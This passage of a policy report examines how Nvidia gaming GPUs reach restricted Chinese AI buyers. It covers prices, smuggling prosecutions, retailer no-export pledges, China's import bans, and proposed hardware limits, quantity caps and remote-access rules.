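The best accelerator of 2025 already exceeded the fivefold gap that IAPS expected for 2035 on every measure except memory bandwidth. Training speed depends on all these measures together, so the real gap is probably smaller than the largest numbers here. The middle column is more relevant for a Chinese buyer, because the H200 is the strongest Nvidia accelerator with a realistic chance of a license. The RTX 5090 compares better with the H200 than the RTX 4090 did with the H100 on every measure except memory size.

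The gap seems to be widening over the long term. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed grew by 62 percent a year. Part of that growth came from a jump in 2017, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores. From that year's V100 to the B300, speed rose 18-fold, or about 43 percent a year. The study left out gaming cards, but the TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card grew by only a little over 20 percent a year from 2018 to 2025.

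Memory bandwidth follows the same pattern. Among the data-center GPUs, it grew by 27 percent a year in those with HBM, about 14 percentage points faster than in those with GDDR, the type of memory that gaming cards use.

Nvidia could quickly cut the B300's lead in 16-bit training arithmetic from 10.7-fold to 5.4-fold by lifting the limit on 32-bit additions, which would require no change to the silicon.

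#### What became of the price advantage

At its launch price, the RTX 5090 roughly fit IAPS's estimate that consumer cards offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-center accelerators. Compared with an H100 at $25,000, it offered 5.3 times as much TPP per dollar and 2.6 times as much 16-bit training arithmetic per dollar. At November 2026 prices, these ratios fall to 1.8 and 0.9. The Next Web reports that card makers blamed the price increases on a shortage of memory chips. The later ratios still assume a $25,000 H100, so the RTX 5090 would compare better if accelerator prices have also risen.

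Card prices also leave out much of the cost of running a cluster. Luo and colleagues valued an RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour and an H200 at $4.00, which gave the gaming card 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But the $0.31 is their own cost for hardware and electricity, spread over five years, while the $4.00 is a commercial rental price that includes the provider's profit.

At $0.31 an hour, an RTX 5090 costs about $13,600 over five years, nearly seven times its launch price. An H200 does 4.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so a lab could spend up to $64,000 on owning and running one over the same period before the RTX 5090 became cheaper for the same work. If the H200 cost as much as an H100, the chip and its electricity would probably come to less than half of that, leaving plenty for a share of the server. Labs therefore have little financial reason to train on RTX 5090s unless they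 can't buy H200s at normal prices.

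## How many consumer cards reach restricted buyers

Chinese companies and laboratories are the main customers who can't simply buy H200s, so they have the best reason to fill servers with gaming cards. Some do, but nobody has published a reliable count. Nvidia doesn't report its sales of each gaming card by country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't publish notifications. News reports add to the confusion when they treat every gaming card in a Chinese server as contraband. Many of these cards reached China legally:

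| Route to a Chinese server | Examples | Public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful sale of ordinary cards | RTX 3090, RTX 5080, and the RTX 4090 before November 17, 2023 | News reports about workshops and resellers | No totals, and most buyers want the cards for games |
| Lawful sale of cards redesigned for China | RTX 4090D, 5090D and 5090D V2 | Nvidia's launches and published software tests | No sales figures |
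| Smuggling | RTX 4090 since November 17, 2023, and RTX 5090 | Court documents, interviews and street prices | Cases rarely count gaming cards separately |

The legality of a sale also depends on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that it considers a risk, and sellers need a license to supply many of the Chinese companies on it with anything covered by American export rules, including an exempt graphics card. An RTX 5080 can therefore enter China and reach a distributor in Shenzhen lawfully, but the distributor breaks the rules if it then sells the card to one of these companies without a license.

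### Cards that entered China lawfully

IAPS concluded in 2024 that Chinese organizations were likely using American-designed gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI work. It relied on news reports about refitted cards and resellers who stockpiled them. In late 2023, for example, technology sites showed Chinese workshops rebuilding RTX 4090s for servers. Nvidia had sold the card openly in China until a few weeks earlier, so an RTX 4090 in a Chinese data center may have been imported legally.

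These reports show that the trade exists but give little evidence of its size. Workshops also sell to hobbyists and small companies in other countries. One popular product is the RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 gaming card, with its memory doubled from 11 GB to 22 GB. The card is useful for running small models, but 3A090 has never covered it, and many of its buyers are outside China.

Sales of redesigned cards are equally hard to trace, and no public source shows what share of them went into servers. Nvidia sold the RTX 4090D and 5090D through ordinary shops, where a start-up could buy them as easily as a gamer. In one documented AI use, KTransformers ran DeepSeek's R1 with a single RTX 4090D, but that test involved only one card in a research project.

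American officials could not easily find out how many consumer cards reach restricted buyers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* describes verifying who uses American chips, and for what, as nearly impossible once the chips are in China. Exempt gaming cards are harder to track than H200s because they arrive without any filing and pass through several resellers, while H200s arrive in large orders for known companies.

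### Smuggled cards in American court cases

Two American prosecutions involve GeForce cards, and in both the cards appear to be a sideline to the trade in accelerators.

In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the company exported GPUs to China without licenses between October 2022 and July 2025. Investigators found a shipment from December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies never paid ALX, and the money came instead from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

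The department's announcement describes a top AI chip but doesn't mention gaming cards. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that, according to court documents, the December 2024 shipment included both H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reports that the gaming cards came from the board maker PNY and that ALX had bought more than 200 H100s. Neither report gives the number of RTX 4090s. At $25,000 for an H100 and $2,000 for a gaming card, 200 H100s would be worth as much as 2,500 RTX 4090s.

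In the other, much larger case, the US Department of Justice announced charges on October 1, 2026, against the owner of a Californian technology company over servers that allegedly went to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million*, reports that both gaming cards are named in the case.

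Judging by the dates and prices, gaming cards probably made up little of the alleged $300 million in smuggled GPU servers. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the alleged shipments ran from 2023 to 2024, through Malaysia and Singapore. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, after those shipments. Kovar also describes an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. Eight RTX 4090s would have cost less than $13,000 at their launch price, so these servers almost certainly held data-center accelerators.

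For scale, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a separate case involving servers worth billions of dollars.

Prosecuted cases are a poor sample of smuggling. Investigators have more reason to pursue a $7.6 million order of servers than a traveler with four graphics cards in a suitcase. Small shipments of gaming cards could therefore be common without being prosecuted.

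### What smugglers and resellers told Gamers Nexus

Gamers Nexus, an American hardware channel, investigated this smaller trade and published its findings as a video in August 2025 and as text that December. Its reporters spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and recorded over 12 hours of interviews with middlemen, repairers and users. They also spoke to a buyer in the United States who stripped graphics cards and shipped the processors to Chinese companies. A viewer met another smuggler, who drove around several western states with a GPU testing rig in his Prius.

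Removing the processors from the cards makes smuggling easier. A boxed RTX 5090 is about the size of a small suitcase, while the bare processor fits in a pocket, and a Chinese workshop can build it into a new card. The shipment is still illegal because the export rules also cover the bare processor.

Several people in China told Gamers Nexus that everyone involved keeps "one eye open, one eye closed". Buying an American card is not a crime under Chinese law, so sellers had little reason to hide and the trade was easy to film. The interviews are good evidence of how cards reach China, but the investigation did not measure how many do. Gamers Nexus puts the black market in AI GPUs at billions of dollars a year, a figure that includes accelerators.

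#### What Chinese prices show

Peddie reports in *Second best not good enough, says China*, citing the online retailer JD.com, that an RTX 5090 has sold illegally in China for 91,999 yuan (roughly $13,000). Nvidia's official launch price for the RTX 5090D was 16,499 yuan, and American buyers were paying a little over $7,000 for an RTX 5090 in October 2026.

A gap of about $6,000 per card would make smuggling profitable. It would also suggest that smugglers bring in too few cards to meet demand, because a plentiful supply would push the Chinese price down toward the American one. But this estimate relies on a single asking price, and most buyers may pay less.

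At $13,000 a card, smuggled RTX 5090s would be a bad purchase for a company that trains models. It takes 4.7 of them to match one H200 in 16-bit training, and they would cost about $61,000, more than twice the normal price of an H200. The redesigned card, the RTX 5090D, was a far better deal at its official price. By TPP, 3.3 of them equal one H100, and they would have cost less than $8,000. A company that wanted gaming cards for AI therefore had a strong reason to buy the lawful version.

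### Micro Center's declaration

At the start of October 2026, the American computer chain Micro Center began asking buyers of the RTX 5090 to sign a form promising that the card would stay in the country. The news came from a customer who bought a complete PC at the Tustin, California, store and posted the form on Reddit. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* reports that the store scanned the customer's driver's license and that the manager said the procedure was two days old. According to Niederste-Berg's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme*, the procedure applies to single cards as well as complete PCs.

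Micro Center requires RTX 5090 buyers to show photo ID and give their legal name, address, phone number and email address. If someone else will use the card, the buyer must also name that person and say where the card will be installed and how it will be used, according to *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Buyers also sign a pledge with the slogan "No export - no exceptions" (Morales, 2026, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*).

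Micro Center customers who buy an RTX 5090 have to promise not to send it anywhere abroad. This pledge is stricter than the law, which lets an exporter send the card to a local buyer in Germany without a license.

TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) describes the form as following federal guidance against diversion, but apparently not as a federal mandate. Retailers still have a legal reason to ask for it, because American rules forbid selling a controlled item for export while knowing that the export is illegal. A signed declaration helps the store show that it did not know of any plan to export the card illegally, and makes it harder for the buyer to claim ignorance later.

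#### Do stores record serial numbers?

Reports conflict on whether Micro Center can trace the hardware by serial number. The store manager said that it could and that the buyer accepted criminal liability, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026), a Hungarian report. But 凤凰网 found no serial number on the form and got no reply from Micro Center. Both accounts could be right if the store links the serial number to the receipt instead.

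If customs officers found an RTX 5090 in a shipment, they would need a sales record that included its serial number to trace the buyer. Even that record would be of little use if a smuggler had discarded the board and shipped only the processor.

A purchase limit would probably hinder smugglers more. Two people in the Reddit discussion said Micro Center had refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had already bought one. If this is a general policy, a smuggler would need a different buyer for every card. The claims are unconfirmed, and buyers could still go to other retailers. Another customer recalled signing a longer form at a different retailer in the summer of 2025, so Micro Center may not have been the first to require a form.

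### Beijing's bans on Nvidia's Chinese cards

China was already refusing its weaker version of the RTX 5090 when American shops were trying to keep the original card in the country. In May 2026, Chinese customs told logistics companies and card makers that it would not approve imports of this version, the RTX 5090D V2. Peddie reports that the decision covered only this model and that Nvidia had no advance notice. HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, first reported the decision after speaking to Chinese board makers, who had received no explanation.

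In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 accelerator. That September, it reportedly moved against the RTX PRO 6000D, a card for professional users. The ban of May 2026 applied instead to a card that Nvidia sold to gamers.

Banning the V2 removes a cheap competitor to Chinese AI chips. Peddie calls the ban strategically incoherent, arguing that Nvidia had already made the V2 unsuitable for serious AI work and that blocking it would therefore not help Chinese AI chips, but this underrates the card. It has a TPP of 4,750 and runs small models well, while Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator has a TPP of roughly 5,000. Reuters reported in 2024 that the 910B cost around 120,000 yuan, over seven times the V2's launch price. The Huawei chip has more memory and better links, but a company with modest needs could save a lot of money with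 the gaming card.

Beijing may also have wanted leverage in negotiations. IFP, an American think tank, suggested that China's earlier restrictions on Nvidia may have been a way to obtain the B30A, a much stronger accelerator that Nvidia hoped to sell there. The same reasoning could apply to the V2, but Beijing has not publicly stated either motive.

The ban did not remove the cards already in China. It also left the RTX 5080 on sale, with a TPP of about 3,600 and 16 GB of memory. For a buyer who needs processing power more than memory, four RTX 5080s are roughly equivalent to three RTX 5090Ds.

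### How large could a stockpile become?

IAPS tried to estimate how many high-end gaming cards China could collect if it made a serious effort. It simulated purchases through 2035 by what it called the stockpiler, meaning Chinese actors who want as many of the cards as they can get. The result depends on how much they spend, how much of the consumer market is open to them and how the United States reacts. IAPS considered three scenarios:

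| Scenario | How the stockpiler gets cards | IAPS's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Lawful imports, without provoking stricter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and policy on consumer cards changes little |
| Massive investment | Very large lawful imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would probably react; useful as an upper bound |
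| Improved enforcement | Lawful imports with less access to the market, plus smuggling | Shows what stricter policy could achieve |

IAPS thought a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third.

Even without such enforcement, the stockpile would likely provide at most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from AI chips made in China. But China could still use it to replicate GPT-4 and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing power as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to need.

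#### What has happened since 2024

IAPS correctly expected Chinese AI chips to be about as fast as the best gaming cards. The Ascend 910B's TPP is within about 5 percent of the RTX 4090's.

The forecast of Chinese output is harder to check because many of Huawei's chips were not made in China. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. The 910B uses one such die and the newer 910C uses two. If every die worked, they would provide about as much computing power as 2.8 million RTX 4090s. Matching one fifth of that would take about 560,000 RTX 4090s, and there is no public sign that anyone has collected that many.

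This silence is only weak evidence, because the stockpiler in the baseline scenario tries not to attract attention. But 560,000 RTX 4090s would draw up to 250 megawatts, not counting servers and cooling, and a building that held them all would be one of the world's larger data centers. If the cards were spread over hundreds of companies, they would be much harder to notice but also much less useful for a single training run.

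The supply of suitable cards has differed from the baseline. IAPS expected the main threat to lawful imports to come from the United States and its allies. The United States did restrict the fastest cards, but China banned the V2. Prices have also risen, so 100,000 RTX 5090s that would have cost $200 million at the American launch price would cost more than $700 million at October 2026 prices.

Chinese developers have also reached one of IAPS's milestones without a stockpile of gaming cards. DeepSeek's V3, trained on H800 accelerators, matched or beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests in December 2024. A developer could have trained a comparable model on stockpiled gaming cards, but by then no large Chinese developer needed them for that.

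### The alternatives open to Chinese buyers

IAPS thought China's interest in gaming cards would depend mainly on how many AI chips it could make itself. Chinese companies can also smuggle accelerators or rent them abroad. Gaming cards become more attractive when these options get scarcer or more expensive, so demand can rise even if the cards themselves don't change.

In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. It also expected that capacity at the Chinese foundry SMIC would no longer limit production of Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of that year. Chipmakers also need HBM, which is hard for China to obtain because BIS controls it. Gaming cards come with their own GDDR memory, so Chinese companies could still use them if they had plenty of processors but too little HBM. Most AI programs also already run on Nvidia's cards, while developers often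 have to adapt them for Huawei's.

**Smuggled accelerators.** The research group Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025 they added up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or produced itself. Some allegations may be false and some smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI does not treat the total as a ceiling. It also made a separate estimate from the number of sellers and the size of their deals, based partly on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). The two ranges overlap substantially. A company that can buy smuggled H100s has little use for smuggled gaming cards, except for small jobs.

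A Chinese company can rent accelerators in a data center abroad without importing them, but this became harder in autumn 2026. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia set its overseas partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business, and that the American government's control on remote access followed in November. Downing also reports a shortage of the Nvidia cards that China may lawfully buy, and a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300 accelerators.

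Licensed H200s could again reduce demand for gaming cards if both governments allow enough sales. But in late 2026, several alternatives to gaming cards were becoming scarcer at the same time. IAPS's model would predict more interest in gaming cards under these conditions, though the cards' high prices and Beijing's ban discourage it.

### The size of the risk

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had imported legally or produced about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The table compares this with different numbers of RTX 5090Ds, by TPP:

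| RTX 5090Ds in AI servers | H100 equivalents | Compared with China's legal and domestic supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.25% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 25% |

These percentages overstate the gaming cards' usefulness, because the cards have less memory and slower links than data-center accelerators. Hundreds of thousands of gaming cards would have to reach AI servers to change China's national position much, and the public evidence is far from showing that. The court cases establish fewer than a thousand smuggled GeForce cards. Lawful sales could plausibly have put many more into servers, perhaps tens of thousands, but that is a guess based on how easy the cards were to buy.

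A few dozen cards can be enough for a single laboratory. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS could count only the chips that the documents named, and the average price of about $30,000 suggests that most were accelerators. A similar laboratory that wanted to run or adapt a mid-sized model could buy 50 exempt gaming cards from local shops, and no American agency would be notified.

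## Other ways to separate the two: built-in limits, quantity limits and rules on use

3A090 applies to each product separately, so a laboratory can collect 50 exempt gaming cards without anyone noticing. Several proposals would change this by making chips that don't work well in large groups, counting how much computing power each buyer receives, or regulating what data centers do with their chips. Most are still only proposals, but a BIS rule on use took effect in November 2026.

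### Limits built into the chip

When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote 3A090 in October 2023, it also asked the public for technical ways to exempt some chips from that entry and from 4A090, the matching entry for computers. It had in mind features that would stop a buyer from combining a chip with many others to train large AI models. A chip with such a feature could be exempt even if its maker sold it for data centers.

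The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, welcomed the request and argued that technical solutions could supplement export controls. It also announced its own project on governing chips through their hardware. In January 2024, CNAS (2024), an American think tank, proposed secure mechanisms in chips that could be adapted to new export rules through a software update. It warned that far-reaching controls are hard to enforce and could push other countries to build supply chains without American companies.

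The most direct answer to BIS came from RAND, an American research organization. Its January 2024 working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examined two designs, "fixed set" and "offline licensing".

#### Chips that work only in a small group

In a fixed set, each chip can exchange data at high speed only with a few chips the manufacturer chose. One way to build this is to give every chip a secret key and a list of its permitted partners. When the chips start up, each proves its identity by signing a random number with its key. A chip then blocks or slows traffic with any chip that isn't on its list. A buyer could use eight accelerators as a unit but couldn't join a thousand such units into a training cluster.

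A gaming card could have an empty list, and most owners wouldn't notice, because games run on one card. But the RTX 5090 has no dedicated link to block. It sends data over PCI Express to the computer's main processor, which can pass it on to any other card. Nvidia's driver already blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, but the block does little to slow training on a small group of cards.

To hinder training, the chip would have to limit how fast it sends data over PCI Express to any destination. This would do little harm to games on a desktop PC, where finished frames go to the screen through a separate cable. But many gaming laptops send frames back through the main processor, which takes about 4 GB per second at 4K resolution and 120 frames per second. The limit would therefore have to be a little higher, perhaps 5 GB per second.

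With such a limit, RTX 5090s training a model with 14 billion weights would need about 11 seconds to exchange their corrections after every step, compared with 0.9 seconds now. The limit would also slow down video editors and engineers who copy large results back from the card.

The limit would hardly affect buyers who run finished models. If each card holds a block of layers, it passes on only a short list of numbers for each token, about 14 kilobytes for DeepSeek's V3. At 5 GB per second, a card could pass on about 350,000 tokens per second, far more than it could process. Training methods that exchange corrections only once every 100 steps would also avoid most of the delay, because the 11 seconds for each exchange would average about 0.1 seconds per step.

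Nvidia would have to build the limit, and BIS would have to check that buyers could not remove it. BIS has not exempted chips with such a limit.

#### Chips that need periodic authorization

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid digital license that the manufacturer or a regulator has signed for that chip. The license permits a certain amount of use, which the chip counts. When that amount runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner installs a new license. The license is a small file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. A smuggler could still sell a stolen accelerator, but the buyer would have to find a way to renew its license.

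Licenses that must be renewed regularly are much easier to manage for a few thousand data centers than for gamers. Manufacturers shipped about 11.6 million desktop graphics cards in one quarter of 2025. If shipments continued at that rate and each card needed a new license every three months for three years, the licensing office would eventually have to issue about 1.5 million licenses a day.

Software could issue that many licenses, but the office would also have to decide which ones to refuse. It would know the chip's identity but not whether the card was in a bedroom or a server rack. It could ask owners to identify themselves and explain their use, but that would be a heavy burden on people who want to play games. If the office made a mistake or closed, gamers' cards would stop working. Cards already on the market, including every RTX 4090 and 5090, would keep working without a license.

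CNAS (December 2024) described hardware-enabled mechanisms as built into data-center AI hardware. If only data-center chips must carry the mechanism, someone must first decide which chips qualify as data-center chips. Offline licensing would then add a safeguard to accelerators without replacing the "designed or marketed" test.

#### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has tried to make its gaming cards less useful for mining cryptocurrency. In early 2021, miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. That February, Nvidia introduced the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculation used to mine Ethereum and cut mining speed by about half. Ethereum was then the most popular currency among miners who used graphics cards. Nvidia soon added the limiter to other gaming cards and sold miners a separate line of products. Developers of mining software eventually found ways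 around the limiter.

Recognizing AI work would be harder than recognizing Ethereum mining, which repeated one known calculation that no game needed. AI programs multiply matrices of many sizes, and so do games when they use a neural network to sharpen the picture. A limiter could detect long periods of heavy matrix multiplication, but it would also restrict students and hobbyists who run AI models at home. Developers could avoid detection by breaking the work into shorter pieces.

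Limiting a card's arithmetic is simpler than trying to recognize the program it is running. Nvidia already does this with the reduced TPP of the RTX 5090D and the half-speed 32-bit additions on its gaming cards. These are today's built-in limits, and they slow AI work on each card but don't stop anyone from buying more cards.

### Counting computing power per buyer

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) included a license exception for small buyers of advanced chips, called Low Processing Performance. It let exporters send each buyer chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year without a license. The exception did not cover China, other arms-embargoed countries, Macau or companies headquartered in any of them.

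The allowance equals about 1,700 H100s, or 4,012 RTX 5090s at a TPP of 6,704 each. If each RTX 5090 sustained the speed that Luo and colleagues measured on 96 cards, together they could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 300 days. They would probably be slower in practice, but a buyer could still get a nontrivial amount of computing power without a license.

BIS tried to stop buyers from splitting their purchases to get around the limit. It counted shipments from all exporters together and defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries shared one allowance. Before the first shipment, the buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to notify BIS before any single shipment with a total TPP of 3.2 million, about 200 H100s or 480 RTX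 5090s.

An exporter could not see what its competitors had sold to the same buyer, so only BIS could add up the shipments. A smuggler who set up ten apparently unconnected companies could claim ten allowances. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed reducing the allowance to the 3.2 million level in countries with a high risk of smuggling. Buyers there could still get up to about 1,700 chips if BIS and other agencies had certified the chips above the lower limit as secure, for example because of hardware-enabled mechanisms built into them.

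#### Why the allowance did not limit gaming cards

The figure of 4,012 RTX 5090s is only a conversion of the allowance into gaming cards, which exporters could have shipped without it. In the same regulation, BIS extended ACA, the license exception that requires no notification, to every country except the arms-embargoed ones and Macau, but not to companies headquartered in those places. Because ACA has no quantity limit, an exporter could have sent 50,000 RTX 5090s to a local company in Brazil without using any of the allowance.

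The allowance also counted only chips in paragraph .a, so slower gaming cards, such as the RTX 5080, would not have counted toward it. BIS also planned limits for whole countries, generally 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. It intended to count only chips it had licensed, so gaming cards exported under ACA would not have counted toward these either.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, which ended the allowance. If BIS kept the 2025 wording of License Exception ACA, the exception covers local buyers in Singapore and Brazil, and exporters don't need a license to send them RTX 5090s.

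#### What a limit on gaming cards would involve

A quantity limit that counted every gaming card would not stop individual gamers from buying cards. One RTX 5090 would use 0.025 percent of an allowance of 26.9 million TPP, and the film studio that wanted 200 would use 5 percent. But an ordinary wholesaler would quickly reach the limit, after about 13,600 RTX 5070s, even if it sold each one to a different person.

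BIS could leave out distributors and count only purchases by final users, but then shops would have to identify their customers and report to a common register. Micro Center already takes the names of people who buy an RTX 5090. A register for every graphics card would cover millions of sales a year to catch a few large buyers, and Chinese shops would have no reason to cooperate with an American agency. The register would also miss anyone who bought used cards or sent many people to buy new ones.

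Some legitimate users need a lot of cards. A chain of internet cafés with 7,500 PCs would exceed the allowance if it put an RTX 5080 in each. It could apply for a license, but BIS would have to check that the cards were in the cafés.

#### Registering clusters

Regulators could instead look for large groups of chips that are already working together. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters in the United States. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The order did not distinguish between accelerators and gaming cards. At 8-bit precision, about 120,000 RTX 5090s would have reached the computing threshold.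 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

BIS used a similar idea for exports in the Diffusion Rule. It asked for NAC notifications to include a chip's memory bandwidth and whether the chips were going into a cluster. If they were, the exporter had to give the finished cluster's total TPP and say whether outside customers would use it. This information would have helped BIS distinguish a film studio's order from an AI company's, even if both wanted the same gaming card. The weakness is that exporters rely on buyers for the answers.

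Proposals for international treaties go further by letting inspectors check the answers. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights they are training. Inspectors would visit a random sample of registered chips and compare the saved weights with the owner's account of what it had trained. They would have a high chance of catching an owner who had secretly used thousands of chips to train a forbidden model, even if they examined only a small share of the chips.

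In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted a treaty with a much lower threshold than the earlier executive order. It would require monitoring of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. If gaming cards were counted by TPP, a cluster could have up to 37 RTX 5090s without monitoring. Luo and colleagues' first 24 cards would have been below the limit, but 96 would have exceeded it.

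A low threshold can cover groups of gaming cards that nobody uses for AI. An internet café with 100 RTX 5080s has more total TPP than 16 H100s. The treaty's definition counts chips at one location as a cluster, so its drafters would need an exception for cafés or a way to show that the PCs work separately. A higher threshold would avoid this problem but leave more small training runs unmonitored.

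Governments would also have to find unregistered clusters, so Aarne and Petrie's plan to leave consumer cards out of a treaty depends on intelligence agencies as well as inspectors. No such treaty exists. BIS can ask about a cluster before approving an export, but it can't send inspectors into Chinese data centers without China's consent.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import an accelerator could legally rent one abroad. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule only partly reverses that position. It still applies to the supply of chips, but whether a license is needed depends on whom the data center serves.

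BIS requires a license if the exporter knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will give companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau access to a "significant" amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 1,790 RTX 5090s, in one data center or several linked ones.

If a data center starts to provide more than the limit to Chinese companies after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a license, even if the original sale did not require one. Data centers that were already doing so on November 19, 2026, have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS reviews applications case by case.

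#### Are gaming cards covered?

Gaming cards fall under the rule only if they are in 3A090 or a related entry, as the RTX 4090 and 5090 are. For a German-owned data center in Germany, the rule gives these results:

| Cards | What they do for Chinese companies | Total TPP | License under the remote-access rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 RTX 5090s | Train AI models | 11.4 million | No, below the limit |
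| 2,000 RTX 5090s | Train AI models | 13.4 million | Yes |
| 2,000 RTX 5090s | Recommend products in an online shop | 13.4 million | No, BIS exempts commercial recommender systems |
| 2,000 RTX 5090s | Stream video games to players | 13.4 million | Yes |
| 10,000 RTX 5080s | Train AI models | 36 million | No, the cards are outside 3A090 |

The last two rows show what the rule wrongly restricts and what it misses. BIS exempts recommender systems because it considers them harmless to national security, and one could argue the same for streaming games or rendering films. The case-by-case review may help companies that do this work, but they still have to apply. A Chinese company can rent three times the "significant" amount of computing power to train AI models if the data center uses RTX 5080s.

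The rule is less clear about a data center with both kinds of card. Suppose one has 1,700 RTX 5090s and 1,000 RTX 5080s, all serving Chinese companies. Their combined TPP is about 15 million, which is over the limit, but the RTX 5090s alone stay below it. The operator needs a license for the RTX 5090s if BIS counts all the computing power that customers can use, but not if it counts only 3A090 chips.

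BIS could close the gap by counting exempt cards toward the limit and requiring a license for them in large data centers. This would not burden gamers, because it takes more than 2,500 exempt cards to reach 12 million TPP. But exporters would have to check where bulk orders of ordinary gaming cards end up, which distributors usually don't know.

#### Who has to find out

The rule depends heavily on what companies know about their customers. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to check customers thoroughly, including for indirect Chinese ownership. A data center can find out who rents its servers more easily than a card maker can find out who owns its cards. However, a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary or split its work among several unconnected operators, staying below the limit at each.

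BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The agency also plans to monitor whether governments tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements for chips. That gives other governments a reason to help stop evasion, though they must first detect it.

The rule does not affect gaming cards that a Chinese company already owns and uses itself, such as exempt cards bought in a shop in Shenzhen, because neither the purchase nor the use involves remote access.

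### Bills that would track chips

The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would require exporters to use a mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted advanced chips to a forbidden destination. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it is one of three chip-security bills that senators are considering for the annual defense bill. The final text of the defense bill is due in December 2026.

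#### Would it cover gaming cards?

The May 2025 bill defined the chips it covered mainly by whether they fell under control-list entries such as 3A090 and 4A090. It had no separate exemption for gaming cards. The RTX 5090 would therefore need a security mechanism, while the RTX 5080 and the RTX 5090D would not, because the consumer exemption keeps them out of 3A090. License exceptions would not free the RTX 5090 from this requirement, since they remove the need for a license but leave the card on the list.

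If the final text keeps this definition, the requirement would reach far beyond China. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to covered products exported to or moved within any foreign country. An RTX 5090 sent to a gamer in Germany would then need a security mechanism, even though the exporter needs no license to send it there. Congress could avoid this by limiting the bill to chips designed or marketed for data centers, but the bill would then have the weaknesses of that test.

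Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit authority to control remote access to items under American export rules. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. The bill leaves the choice of products largely to BIS and would not by itself require a license for renting any particular gaming card.

#### How a chip can show where it is

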